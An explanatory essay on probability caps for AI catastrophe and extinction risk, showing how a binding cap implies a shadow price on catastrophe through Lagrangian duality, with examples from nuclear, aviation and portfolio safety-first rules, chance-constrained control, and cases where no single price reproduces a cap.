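# Shadow prices of catastrophe implied by probability caps on AI risk

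## Probability caps on AI catastrophe

A probability cap is a rule that forbids any option whose probability of catastrophe exceeds a stated number. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits since at least the 1980s. Some AI researchers now want one for AI because they think a sufficiently capable system could kill a great many people, or everyone. Economists usually recommend an expected-value rule instead, which selects the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of benefits and losses. An official needs only one probability to apply a cap, but an expected-value rule also requires a size for every benefit and loss in a common unit, including the loss of the human race.

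The word "catastrophe" covers two events in this debate. Extinction is the death of every human being, and therefore the loss of all later generations. Mass death is the death of millions or billions of people, with some survivors. A cap has to specify which event it limits. An engineered pandemic could well cause mass death without extinction, so a project might meet a one-in-a-million cap on extinction but exceed the same cap on mass death.

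### One project under both rules

Suppose a company asks a government for permission to build and release a new AI system. The system would bring benefits worth $10 trillion if nothing goes wrong, but it has a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. Both figures are hypothetical. If the government refuses, the world stays as it is.

Under a cap of one in a million, the answer is no, because the risk is a hundred times the cap. The official who applies the cap doesn't have to consider the $10 trillion benefit. The answer would be the same if the benefit were $10 billion, or a thousand times larger than the company claims.

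An official with an expected-value rule must first assign a dollar cost to extinction. If that cost is $1,000 trillion and the chance of extinction is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 billion. The expected benefit is just under $10 trillion, about a hundred times as much, so the official approves the project. Under this rule, the size of the benefit and the cost assigned to extinction both matter a great deal, and a high enough cost would reverse the decision.

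When the government follows the cap, the world loses the $10 trillion. This loss is the forgone benefit, which arises because the cap forbids or delays an option. Delay is probably more realistic. If five years of safety work would bring the risk under one in a million, the forgone benefit is roughly what the system would have delivered in those five years, and the rest arrives late.

A cap can also leave benefits unchanged. If the project carried a risk of one in ten million, or if the company had a safer design that was just as useful, the government would make the same choice with or without the cap. A cap is binding only when it changes the choice by ruling out a more beneficial option.

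### Russell's limit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, bases his figure for acceptable extinction risk on nuclear safety. In a December 2025 interview with the journalist Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he reasoned that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He gave a similar figure on 2 December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to a for-profit company. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI says when it*, Russell testified that the range humanity would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". In the same testimony, he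 also used the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards as a benchmark.

The nuclear argument is less rigorous than its numbers make it look. Russell makes the limit for extinction ten to a hundred times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, but he does not derive that factor. Scaling the limit in proportion to deaths would have made it far stricter. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, for example, extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many, and the matching limit would be around one in eight trillion a year, even without counting future generations. It seems fairer to read Russell's number as a ceiling, because the limit for extinction can hardly be more lenient than the limit for a meltdown, and he makes it stricter by a modest margin.

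Russell's limit serves his purpose as a ceiling. He told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". If the smaller multiple applies to the lenient end of his range and the larger to the strict end, both imply an extinction risk of about one in 1,000 a year. The company heads Whitworth lists gave much higher numbers for catastrophe from AI: 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20 per cent from Musk and 25 per cent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Those are not annual figures, but even 10 per cent spread evenly over a decade is about 1 per cent a year. That is a million to ten million times Russell's limit, so his multiple is, if anything, too low for these estimates.

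An annual cap suits a nuclear plant, which runs for decades at a roughly steady risk. It is harder to apply to an AI project, which might concentrate most of its danger in a single training run or release. Someone would then have to decide how many years' allowance that one event may use. A cap of one in 100 million per year adds up to about one in a million over a century, so a developer allowed to use a century's allowance at once would face a limit 100 times more lenient.

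Russell bases the number on the comparison with nuclear power. He separately objects that developers run this risk without asking anyone else. In remarks to NDTV, he urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, which would presumably mean one cap for extinction and a more lenient one for mass death.

### Two older limits

Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced a version of the same choice, because some of them worried that an atomic explosion might set off runaway fusion in the air and burn off the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory, is supposed to have set a limit on that risk, but the evidence is second-hand and comes from an interview he gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. According to the magazine Nautilus, Compton decided that work should go on only if the calculated chance was below three in a million.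 The science journalist Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, has Compton approving the test after the calculated odds came out slightly below one in three million. The two figures differ by a factor of nine, and the first is a cap fixed in advance, while the second is an estimate that Compton found low enough.

In Buck's account, as Horgan relays it, Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind. On that account, he was prepared to give up about as large a benefit as anyone in 1942 could have named. But Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Horgan that the idea never worried him, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports his view that the calculations had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". If Bethe is right, Compton's cap was never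 close to binding.

The other comparator comes from aviation, where the evidence is much better. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's standard that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The figure matches the strict end of Russell's range, but it applies to each hour. An aircraft that flew continuously for a year at exactly that rate would run a risk of about one in 114,000. The loss would also be limited to one aircraft and the people on board.

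Caps in different fields vary widely, even when expressed in the same units. Koessler and colleagues report a survey of the limits that regulators set for accidents with 1,000 deaths. The acceptable probability ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion a year. The strictest limit is Switzerland's, for fixed installations and tunnels, and it is a hundred times lower than the lowest probability that Russell proposes for the death of everybody. Part of the gap may come from scope, since Switzerland has many installations and Russell's figure covers the whole world. Similarly, if each of ten AI developers may run a risk of one in 100 million a year, humanity runs a risk of about one in ten million a year.

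### Thresholds in AI governance

By September 2026, American political news commonly compared the risk from AI with the risks of aircraft and reactors. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance of catastrophe from the next generation of aircraft, and observed that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Senator Bernie Sanders had by then proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a ban requires no probability estimate, so it is not a cap in the sense used above.

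The AI rules written by companies and governments mostly use quantities other than the probability of catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold refers to the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk, and places extra duties on their developers. A capability threshold refers to what a model can do, such as giving useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A risk threshold refers to the likelihood and severity of harm. A probability cap is a strictly applied risk threshold for one very severe harm.

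When Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies based on capability thresholds. Companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by capabilities. The nearest to an exception was Google's 2018 commitment to proceed despite material risk only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues count this as a risk threshold, though a very vague one. It is closer to an expected-value rule than to a cap, because a large enough benefit could justify any risk.

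Official texts were no more numerical. The AI Act passage on general-purpose models that Koessler and colleagues quote requires risk management to consider "severity and probability" but gives no figure for either. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or several other measures.

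The discussion was similar at the AI Action Summit in February 2025, where British and OECD officials brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which summarises the discussion, reports that developers commonly set capability thresholds in areas such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Some participants doubted that aviation-style probabilities would work for AI, because it changes constantly, has little accident history and serves no single purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss numerical limits. These accounts date from 2024 and 2025, so they cannot show whether a framework or code revised in 2026 contains a probability of catastrophe.

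Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, the level of risk they consider acceptable, and use it to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. A risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to a harm, connects the two kinds of threshold. For example, a company could use it to estimate how skilled at biology an AI model must be before the chance of a deadly attack passes the acceptable level, and place the capability threshold there.

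They take this indirect route because nobody can yet estimate the risk well. Incident data are scarce, and the events that matter most are rare or have never happened. A strict limit also gives a company a motive to produce a low estimate. But a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions without determining them. So they do not endorse a probability cap, which by definition determines the decision. They also do not propose a number, and their example of a risk threshold limits the rise in the likelihood of a damaging cyberattack to an unspecified "Y percentage points".

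They find that most regulators seem to have copied their caps from other industries, and that few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. They suspect that AI may need one anyway, since its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry, and they note that a regulator can allow for greater benefits by setting a more lenient cap. The cap is then no longer independent of the forgone benefit.

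Experts have not agreed on a method either. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements to experts from government, business, academia and civil society in autumn 2024, and 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Respondents broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking and that companies may underestimate their risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. They did not agree on how to justify any specific threshold. Support for thresholds in general may be weaker than it appears, because the survey never asked directly whether they are appropriate, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions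 may have suggested they are desirable.

### Putting money on small risks

Governments already trade money against small risks of death, usually by using the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the amount people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Dividing $100 by one in 100,000 gives a VSL of $10 million. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The VSL describes how people treat small risks to themselves. It does not measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death, and it has no obvious way of counting people who are not yet born. It therefore fits mass death better than extinction, although even mass death is very different from the risks people face on the road or at work.

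Once officials have a price on catastrophe, from a VSL or another source, they can apply an expected-value rule to the same projects as a cap. In the hypothetical case above, the cap blocked the $10 trillion project, but an official who used the expected-value rule and valued extinction at $1,000 trillion would have approved it. What price on catastrophe would make the expected-value rule approve and block the same projects as the cap?

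## How a binding cap acts as a price

The price that matches a cap depends on what else the government could have approved, so it cannot be found from a single project. Suppose a government can choose among many ways of developing AI, which differ in speed, capability and the amount of testing before release. Each option x has an expected benefit of B(x) dollars and a probability p(x) of causing a catastrophe. Under a probability cap c, the government picks the option with the largest B(x) among those whose p(x) is at most c.

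B(x) already accounts for the chance that a catastrophe cuts off the project's own benefits, which is why the hypothetical $10 trillion project had an expected benefit slightly below $10 trillion. The price covers everything else a catastrophe would destroy, which B(x) leaves out.

### From a limit to a charge

Economists and engineers usually handle a limit of this kind with a method that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. They remove the limit and subtract a charge for exceeding it:

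B(x) − λ(p(x) − c)

The multiplier λ is a sum of money, zero or larger. An option above the cap is charged for its excess probability at the rate λ, and an option below the cap is credited at the same rate. The term λc is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and an official can look for the option with the highest B(x) − λp(x).

This is already an expected-value rule, because a probability is the expected value of an indicator. The indicator here is a variable that equals 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not, so its expected value is 1 × p(x) + 0 × (1 − p(x)) = p(x). Therefore λp(x) is the expected value of a loss that equals λ if the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, λ was the $1,000 trillion cost that the official assigned to extinction.

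It remains to show that the right λ leads to the same choice as the cap. Suppose that at some λ the option with the highest B(x) − λp(x), call it x*, has a probability of exactly c. Let y be any other option that the cap allows. Since x* scores at least as high as y,

B(x*) − λc ≥ B(y) − λp(y)

and therefore

B(y) ≤ B(x*) − λ(c − p(y)).

The cap allows y, so c − p(y) is zero or positive, and B(y) cannot be larger than B(x*). The best option under the price is therefore also the best option under the cap. The proof assumes nothing about how benefits and risks vary across options, but it requires a suitable λ, which does not exist for some sets of options.

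### The price as a slope

Finding λ starts with a graph of the largest expected benefit available at or below each probability of catastrophe, with probability on the horizontal axis and benefit on the vertical axis. This curve is called the benefit-risk frontier. It never falls from left to right, because a looser cap leaves every earlier option open.

Options with equal scores under the price λ lie on a straight line with slope λ. An official who wants the highest score chooses the option where the highest such line touches the frontier. If the frontier is smooth there, it has the same slope as the line. So λ is the slope of the frontier at c, or the extra expected benefit per unit of probability when the cap is loosened slightly. This slope is the cap's shadow price, and in this smooth case it equals the implied price, the loss that an expected-value rule must assign to the catastrophe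 to make the same choice as the cap.

In a hypothetical case, loosening a cap from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent adds $1 trillion of expected benefit. Dividing that by the 0.0001 increase in allowed probability gives a price of about $10 quadrillion, or $10,000 trillion. Like the value of a statistical life, this price is a rate for small changes in risk, not a sum the government would accept in return for certain extinction.

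The price disappears when the cap does not bind. The mathematical condition, known as complementary slackness, is

λ(p(x*) − c) = 0

so either the chosen option sits exactly at the cap or λ is zero. If the most beneficial option of all has a risk below the cap, a looser cap gains nothing, and the frontier is flat at c. Suppose, hypothetically, that the cap is 1 per cent and the most beneficial AI project carries a 0.3 per cent chance of extinction. An official who only applies the cap approves the project, and has no reason to spend even a dollar on cutting its risk to 0.1 per cent. In a world of eight billion people, that cut would save 16 million lives on average. All the risk below the cap is free, and the implied price of the human race is zero.

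### Two hypothetical frontiers

A strict cap does not necessarily imply an enormous price, as two hypothetical frontiers show. Each frontier gives the largest expected benefit B, in trillions of dollars, at every catastrophe probability p.

The levelling frontier is B = 200(1 − e^(−p/0.01)), with B in trillions of dollars. Benefits rise almost in proportion to risk at first, then level off towards $200 trillion. The slope, which is the price, is 20,000 × e^(−p/0.01) trillion dollars, or about $7.4 quadrillion at a 1 per cent cap. The exponential term is never greater than 1, so the price never exceeds $20 quadrillion, however tight the cap.

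The square-root frontier, B = 200 × √(p/0.01), also reaches a benefit of $200 trillion at a risk of 1 per cent, but its slope is 1,000/√p. The price is therefore $10 quadrillion at a cap of 1 per cent and $1 quintillion, or a million trillion dollars, at a cap of one in a million.

| Cap (hypothetical frontiers) | Levelling: benefit | Levelling: price | Square-root: benefit | Square-root: price |
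|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $200 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $632 trillion | $3.2 quadrillion |
| 1 per cent | $126 trillion | $7.4 quadrillion | $200 trillion | $10 quadrillion |
| 0.1 per cent | $19 trillion | $18 quadrillion | $63 trillion | $32 quadrillion |
| One in a million | $20 billion | $20 quadrillion | $2 trillion | $1 quintillion |
| One in 100 million | $200 million | $20 quadrillion | $200 billion | $10 quintillion |

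The 1 per cent row for the levelling frontier is easy to check. If an official prices extinction at $7.4 quadrillion, a project at 1 per cent risk scores about $126 trillion minus $74 trillion, or roughly $53 trillion. The score falls to about $42 trillion at half the risk and about $26 trillion at twice the risk, so the official settles on 1 per cent without any cap.

Tightening the cap from 1 per cent to one in a million makes it 10,000 times stricter. The price rises less than threefold on the levelling frontier but a hundredfold on the square-root frontier, because the curves have different slopes near zero risk. Both curves flatten as risk increases, so the slope at zero risk is the highest price that any cap can imply. That slope is $20 quadrillion on the levelling frontier, but on the square-root frontier the slope grows without limit as risk approaches zero, because a tiny risk brings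 a disproportionately large benefit. With a cap of one in a million, a government accepts one ten-thousandth of the risk it would under a 1 per cent cap and still gets a hundredth of the benefit.

Nobody has measured this slope for AI, and either shape is plausible. If the only way to reduce risk were to run fewer copies of a system, and each copy brought the same small benefit and the same small risk, the frontier would start as a straight line and the price would have a ceiling. But safety engineering often gets more expensive as the remaining risk shrinks. If every tenfold cut in risk cost $10 trillion of expected benefit, another hypothetical figure, the price would be about $4.3 trillion divided by the cap. That is $430 trillion at 1 per cent and $4.3 quintillion at one in a million, so a cap ten times stricter would make the price ten times higher. The second case seems closer to AI,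 since much of the feared risk comes from what a single system can do and would not shrink in proportion to the number of users.

The table also shows that the price a cap implies depends on the frontier. A government that applied a cap of one in a million in both cases would act as if extinction were 50 times worse on the square-root frontier than on the levelling one, although the same people would die. Someone who uses an expected-value rule would call this inconsistent, but a defender of caps can reply that the government never put a price on extinction.

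### Safety-first investors

Economists first examined this disagreement for investors who feared ruin. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety first" rule, under which an investor chooses the portfolio least likely to fall below some disaster level. *Comment* (1974), a reply to a later paper on the rule, contrasts Roy's investor, who aims to survive, with Harry Markowitz's, who maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good each outcome is.

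Browne's *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* explains that Roy considered a single period and used Chebyshev's inequality to reach a criterion close to Markowitz's. The inequality limits the chance of landing far from the average. If a portfolio has average return m and standard deviation s, and the disaster level d is below m, the chance of disaster is at most s²/(m − d)². The investor minimizes this bound by picking the portfolio with the largest (m − d)/s, a ratio that ranks portfolios by safety when the exact probabilities are unknown. Under this criterion, the risk of disaster has no finite price, because no gain can compensate for a higher chance of it. A government that followed the same principle with AI would take the safest option available, whatever benefit it gave up.

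The rule usually credited to Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, is a probability cap. The investor fixes the largest acceptable chance of disaster, then maximises expected return within that limit. Finance still uses variants of this rule. Jansen (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, notes that choosing a portfolio under a limit on value at risk is essentially the same problem. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small stated probability.

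*Safety First* (Levy and Sarnat, 1972) argues that safety first is "an expected utility principle", as its subtitle states. The simplest argument that this holds for Roy's rule assigns a utility of 1 to every outcome above the disaster level and 0 to every outcome below it. Expected utility is then the probability of avoiding disaster, so an investor who maximises it follows Roy's rule. This utility function is the earlier indicator with the signs reversed. It does not yet produce a price, because an investor with these utilities is indifferent between just surviving and getting rich.

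The price appears in Arzac's *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (1974), which starts from a theorem of Markowitz's. If an investor cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and accepts the axioms of expected utility, then the investor must rank portfolios by expected wealth minus a constant λ times the probability of ruin. The corresponding utility equals wealth above the survival level, and wealth minus a fixed penalty of λ below it. Arzac notes in a footnote that the expression used to rank portfolios is the Lagrangian of the capped problem, and cites a 1963 paper on multipliers by Hugh Everett.

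Arzac argues that anyone who accepts expected utility theory should not use a fixed cap, because it breaks two of the theory's axioms. One is continuity, which requires that if a good outcome is better than a modest one, and the modest one is better than ruin, then some gamble between the good outcome and ruin is exactly as attractive as the modest outcome. Under a cap, the gamble is far better than the modest outcome until its chance of ruin reaches the limit, and it is forbidden beyond that, so the two are never equally attractive.

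The independence axiom requires that a preference between two options survive when each is mixed with the same third option. Suppose an investor with a 1 per cent cap on the chance of ruin prefers a profitable option with a 0.9 per cent chance of ruin to a safe but less profitable one with no chance of ruin. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the investor gets the chosen option or a third one with a 1.2 per cent chance of ruin. The overall chance of ruin is 1.05 per cent with the profitable option and 0.6 per cent with the safe one. The cap now rules out the profitable option, so the investor's preference reverses, which violates the axiom.

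The derivation of λ is still sound, because it matches a price to a cap for one fixed set of options. Arzac's objection applies to an investor who keeps the same cap when the options change. He proposes solving the capped problem for every possible cap, plotting the results, and using the plot to weigh the tradeoff and choose among them. He notes that supporters of capped methods admit that the final limit may depend on the expected wealth at stake. Koessler and colleagues allow the same for AI regulators.

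Arzac also proved that a price can reproduce exactly those capped choices where a straight line can touch the frontier from above. He constructed an example with two assets in which one capped choice fails this test. Every capped choice passes if returns are jointly normal and average returns are above the survival level. This covers the standard assumption in portfolio work at the time, but it offers little reassurance about AI, since nobody has a good reason to think that catastrophes follow a normal distribution.

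People do not seem to follow either rule exclusively. In *The safety first expected utility model*, Levy and Levy (2009) found in experiments that safety first strongly influenced choices but could not explain them alone. They proposed a weighted average of safety first and expected utility, and estimated the weights. Such an average also implies a price, because the ratio of the weight on avoiding disaster to the weight on everything else is the rate at which a person trades one for the other.

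### A charge paid on failure

An investor in these models decides once, whereas an AI developer makes many decisions over months or years and can change course as evidence comes in. Control engineers have studied limits on the probability of failure in this setting, usually for robots and vehicles. For example, a robot has to reach a target efficiently despite random disturbances, and the designer must keep its probability of ever hitting an obstacle below a limit. The designer chooses a policy, which specifies what the robot does in every position at every moment.

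A common shortcut is to add up the probabilities of failure at each step. The total can overstate the risk, because a path that would fail at two steps counts twice, so the robot ends up more cautious than the limit requires. The capped problem and its priced version then give different answers. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) avoids the shortcut by following the robot only until it first leaves the safe region or runs out of time. The probability of failure is then the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 if the run ends at the edge of the safe region. The paper adds the multiplier times this indicator to the robot's final cost, so the multiplier applies once if the robot fails, and a robot that finishes safely incurs only the ordinary cost of where it ends up.

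The main theorem gives conditions for strong duality, which means the best policy under the right charge is also the best policy under the cap, at the same cost. This extends the earlier proof's result from a single choice to a policy that reacts to events in continuous time. Patil and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the charge, which starts at zero. If the lowest-cost policy already meets the cap, the procedure stops there because the cap does not bind. Otherwise it raises the charge whenever the failure probability is above the cap and lowers it whenever the probability is below, until the two are equal.

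In their simulations of a small robot and a car, the charge fell as the cap became looser, as the price does on both hypothetical frontiers. With a charge of 0.05, in the units of the robot's cost, the best policy steered the robot towards the obstacle or the outer boundary from most of the safe region, because a crash ends the run and the running costs this saved were greater than the charge. With a charge of 0.13, the best policy pushed the robot hard away from the edges. Part of the charge therefore only offsets what the robot saves by crashing early. The implied price of an AI catastrophe similarly depends on what the benefit figure already includes.

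The simulations provide little evidence about very strict caps, because the procedure stopped once the failure probability was within 0.01 of the limit. That margin is 10,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million cap. The theorem, however, covers any cap strictly between 0 and 1 that meets its conditions.

Earlier results were weaker. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) used the same kind of multiplier to train software under a probability limit, but proved only that its methods reach a locally optimal policy, one that small changes cannot improve. *Chance Constrained Problems* (Branda, 2012) studied a penalty that grows with the size of the breach. It proved that a large enough penalty of this type always produces a choice that meets the cap, and that the best achievable objective values of the capped and penalized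 problems approach each other in the limit, but it did not prove that the choices themselves converge.

A probability cap corresponds to a flat charge per catastrophe, so under a cap on events that kill at least ten million people, the charge is the same for ten million deaths as for a billion. A charge per death, such as one based on the value of a statistical life, instead limits the expected number of deaths. For extinction the two are nearly equivalent, at least if only living people count, because every extinction kills everyone.

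The price can also depend on when the catastrophe happens. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, prove strong duality for a system that runs forever in discrete steps. Their indicator equals 1 only at the first step outside the safe set, so the price is charged only once. They discount future costs but not the probability of failure. A cap on the chance that humanity ever goes extinct would work the same way. At a hypothetical discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a dollar of benefit 50 years from now counts for 23 cents today, but extinction in that year is still charged at the full price. An annual cap such as Russell's instead gives each year its own limit and therefore its own price.

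### What the result requires

Patil and colleagues' theorem for the robot requires the random disturbances to act through the same channels as the controls, and control to be penalized less in the directions where the noise is stronger. These conditions guarantee a single best policy at every charge. They regard the restriction on the channels as more serious, since it excludes systems where the uncertainty comes from parts that the controls reach only indirectly.

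Some policy must also have a failure probability strictly below the cap. Otherwise, even an unlimited charge might not bring the robot's failure probability down to the cap. Finally, the failure probability under the best policy must change continuously with the charge. Patil and colleagues conjecture that this holds under mild assumptions but have not proved it, so the theorem is conditional on it.

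Only the condition on noise and control is specific to machines of this type. In an appendix, Patil and colleagues prove a general version for any problem with one limit and a frontier of any shape. For the choice among AI projects, this version requires an option whose probability of catastrophe is strictly below the cap. There must be a best option at every price, and any options that tie for best must have the same probability of catastrophe. That probability must also change continuously with the price.

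Under these conditions, a price exists. If the cap binds, the best option at a price of zero is too risky. At a high enough price, the best option is no riskier than the cap allows, because a safer alternative exists and the penalty for excess risk outweighs any benefit. As the price rises, the best option's probability of catastrophe moves continuously from above the cap to the cap or below, so it must equal the cap at some price. At that price, the expected-value rule and the cap select the same option.

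Both hypothetical frontiers meet the continuity condition. On the levelling frontier, the chosen probability falls smoothly as the price rises, and reaches zero at $20 quadrillion. On the square-root frontier, it equals the square of the ratio of $1 quadrillion to the price, which gives 1 per cent at $10 quadrillion and one in a million at $1 quintillion. Continuity is less plausible when a government is deciding on a single training run. It can only allow or forbid the run, so as the price rises, the chosen probability jumps from the risk of the run to the risk of doing nothing.

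## When no single price reproduces the cap

A short list of options is enough to test whether a binding cap always has an implied price. Suppose a government caps the probability of extinction at 0.5 per cent and has three options. It can do nothing, for no benefit and no risk. It can approve a modest AI project with an expected benefit of $100 trillion and a risk of 0.1 per cent, or an ambitious one with an expected benefit of $200 trillion and a risk of 1 per cent. The cap rules out the ambitious project, so the government approves the modest one.

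An official with an expected-value rule would make the same choice at many different prices. The modest project beats doing nothing if its benefit is at least as large as the charge for its risk:

$100 trillion ≥ 0.001 × λ, so λ ≤ $100 quadrillion.

It beats the ambitious project if the extra $100 trillion is no larger than the charge for the extra 0.9 percentage points of risk:

$100 trillion ≤ 0.009 × λ, so λ ≥ $11.1 quadrillion.

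The cap therefore has a price range, with the top nine times the bottom. Even an observer who knew all the benefits and risks couldn't say which price in the range, if any, the government had in mind.

The shadow price is zero here, even though the cap binds. With only three options, the benefit-risk frontier is flat from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, where it jumps by $100 trillion. Loosening the cap from 0.5 to 0.51 per cent adds no benefit, because no option has a risk between those figures. When options are discrete, the slope of the frontier at the cap is a poor guide to the implied price, and an analyst has to compare the chosen option with each of the others.

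### A choice that no price explains

Now suppose the modest project is worth only $10 trillion, and nothing else changes. The government still approves it, since it is the most beneficial option under the cap. No single price would lead to the same choice. The price would have to be at most $10 quadrillion, or doing nothing would be better, and at least $21.1 quadrillion, or the ambitious project would be better.

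The scores below are each project's benefit minus the charge for its risk, in trillions of dollars. Doing nothing always scores zero.

| Price of extinction (hypothetical options) | Modest, worth $100 trillion | Modest, worth $10 trillion | Ambitious | Choice if modest is worth $100 trillion | Choice if modest is worth $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 quadrillion | 95 | 5 | 150 | Ambitious | Ambitious |
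| $15 quadrillion | 85 | −5 | 50 | Modest | Ambitious |
| $20 quadrillion | 80 | −10 | 0 | Modest | Nothing or ambitious |
| $50 quadrillion | 50 | −40 | −300 | Modest | Nothing |
| $150 quadrillion | −50 | −140 | −1,300 | Nothing | Nothing |

The ambitious project brings $20 trillion for each 0.1 percentage point of risk, and the modest project brings half that. Any price on extinction low enough to make the modest project worthwhile makes the ambitious one better still, so no price reproduces the cap. A price could do so only if the modest project's benefit were at least $20 trillion. At exactly $20 trillion, only a price of $20 quadrillion works, and above that benefit a range of prices does.

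So some binding caps are not equivalent to any expected-value rule. The earlier proof derives a cap from a price, but the converse does not hold. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) proves the same one-way result for any finite number of limits. The theorem does not rule out cases like the less valuable modest project, which is the best option under the cap but doesn't have the highest score at any price.

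Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, but he did not claim that it always finds one. *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”* disputed the label, pointing to simple problems where each price gives an immediate answer but nobody can see how to combine the answers into a good solution. With the three options here, an official who tried every price would get only "nothing" or "ambitious", and would never learn that the modest project was the best choice under the cap. This doesn't contradict Everett's theorem, but it does show that the label "fail-safe" is more reassuring than it should be.

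Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, acknowledged that for many practical problems the required multipliers do not exist. The standard guarantees that a price exists require a continuous range of options with diminishing returns, so they don't cover a list of separate options, the case that interested Everett most. For problems made up of yes-or-no decisions, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* showed that multipliers can produce the best solution only if it is a corner of the convex set defined by the problem's linear equations. The less valuable modest project fails a similar test because, on a graph of benefit against risk, it lies below the straight line from "nothing" to "ambitious".

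Mathematicians measure this failure by the duality gap. If the score again includes the credit for unused risk allowance, every option the cap allows scores at least as high as its benefit. At each price, the highest score on the list is therefore an upper limit on the benefit available under the cap. The duality gap is the lowest of these limits minus the benefit the government actually gets.

The gap depends on the cap. A cap of 0.1 per cent, exactly the risk of the modest project, would lead to the same choice as the original cap of 0.5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the gap is zero if the modest project is worth $100 trillion. If it is worth $10 trillion, the lowest ceiling is $20 trillion and the gap is $10 trillion. At 0.5 per cent, the gap is about $44 trillion in the first case and about $90 trillion in the second, because the government leaves four fifths of its risk allowance unused.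 A choice has a price if and only if the gap disappears when the cap equals the risk of the chosen option, so a gap at the stated cap does not prove that there is no price.

### Tossing a coin for the ambitious project

The government can restore a price by leaving the decision partly to chance. Suppose it tosses a fair coin, approves the ambitious project on heads and does nothing on tails. The probability of extinction is then 0.5 per cent, exactly the cap, and the expected benefit is $100 trillion, ten times that of the modest project. Loosening the cap by 0.01 percentage points would let the government raise the chance of approval from 50 to 51 per cent, adding $2 trillion of expected benefit. Dividing $2 trillion by 0.0001 gives a price of $20 quadrillion.

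At that price, doing nothing and the ambitious project both score zero, and so does every lottery between them. The fair coin is therefore among the best options, but a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of approval scores just as well, so the official still needs the cap to set the odds.

Lotteries close the gap under a mild condition. Shen, Kübler and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization* that the best lottery is then worth exactly as much as the lowest ceiling in the problem without lotteries. Brooks and Geoffrion's linear programme implies that, with a single cap, the best lottery needs at most two options. If the modest project is worth $100 trillion, the best lottery gives the ambitious project a four in nine chance and the modest one a five in nine chance. Its expected value is about $144 trillion, and the price range shrinks to a single price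 of $11.1 quadrillion. Brooks and Geoffrion remarked that if randomising is acceptable, the problem should have included it from the beginning.

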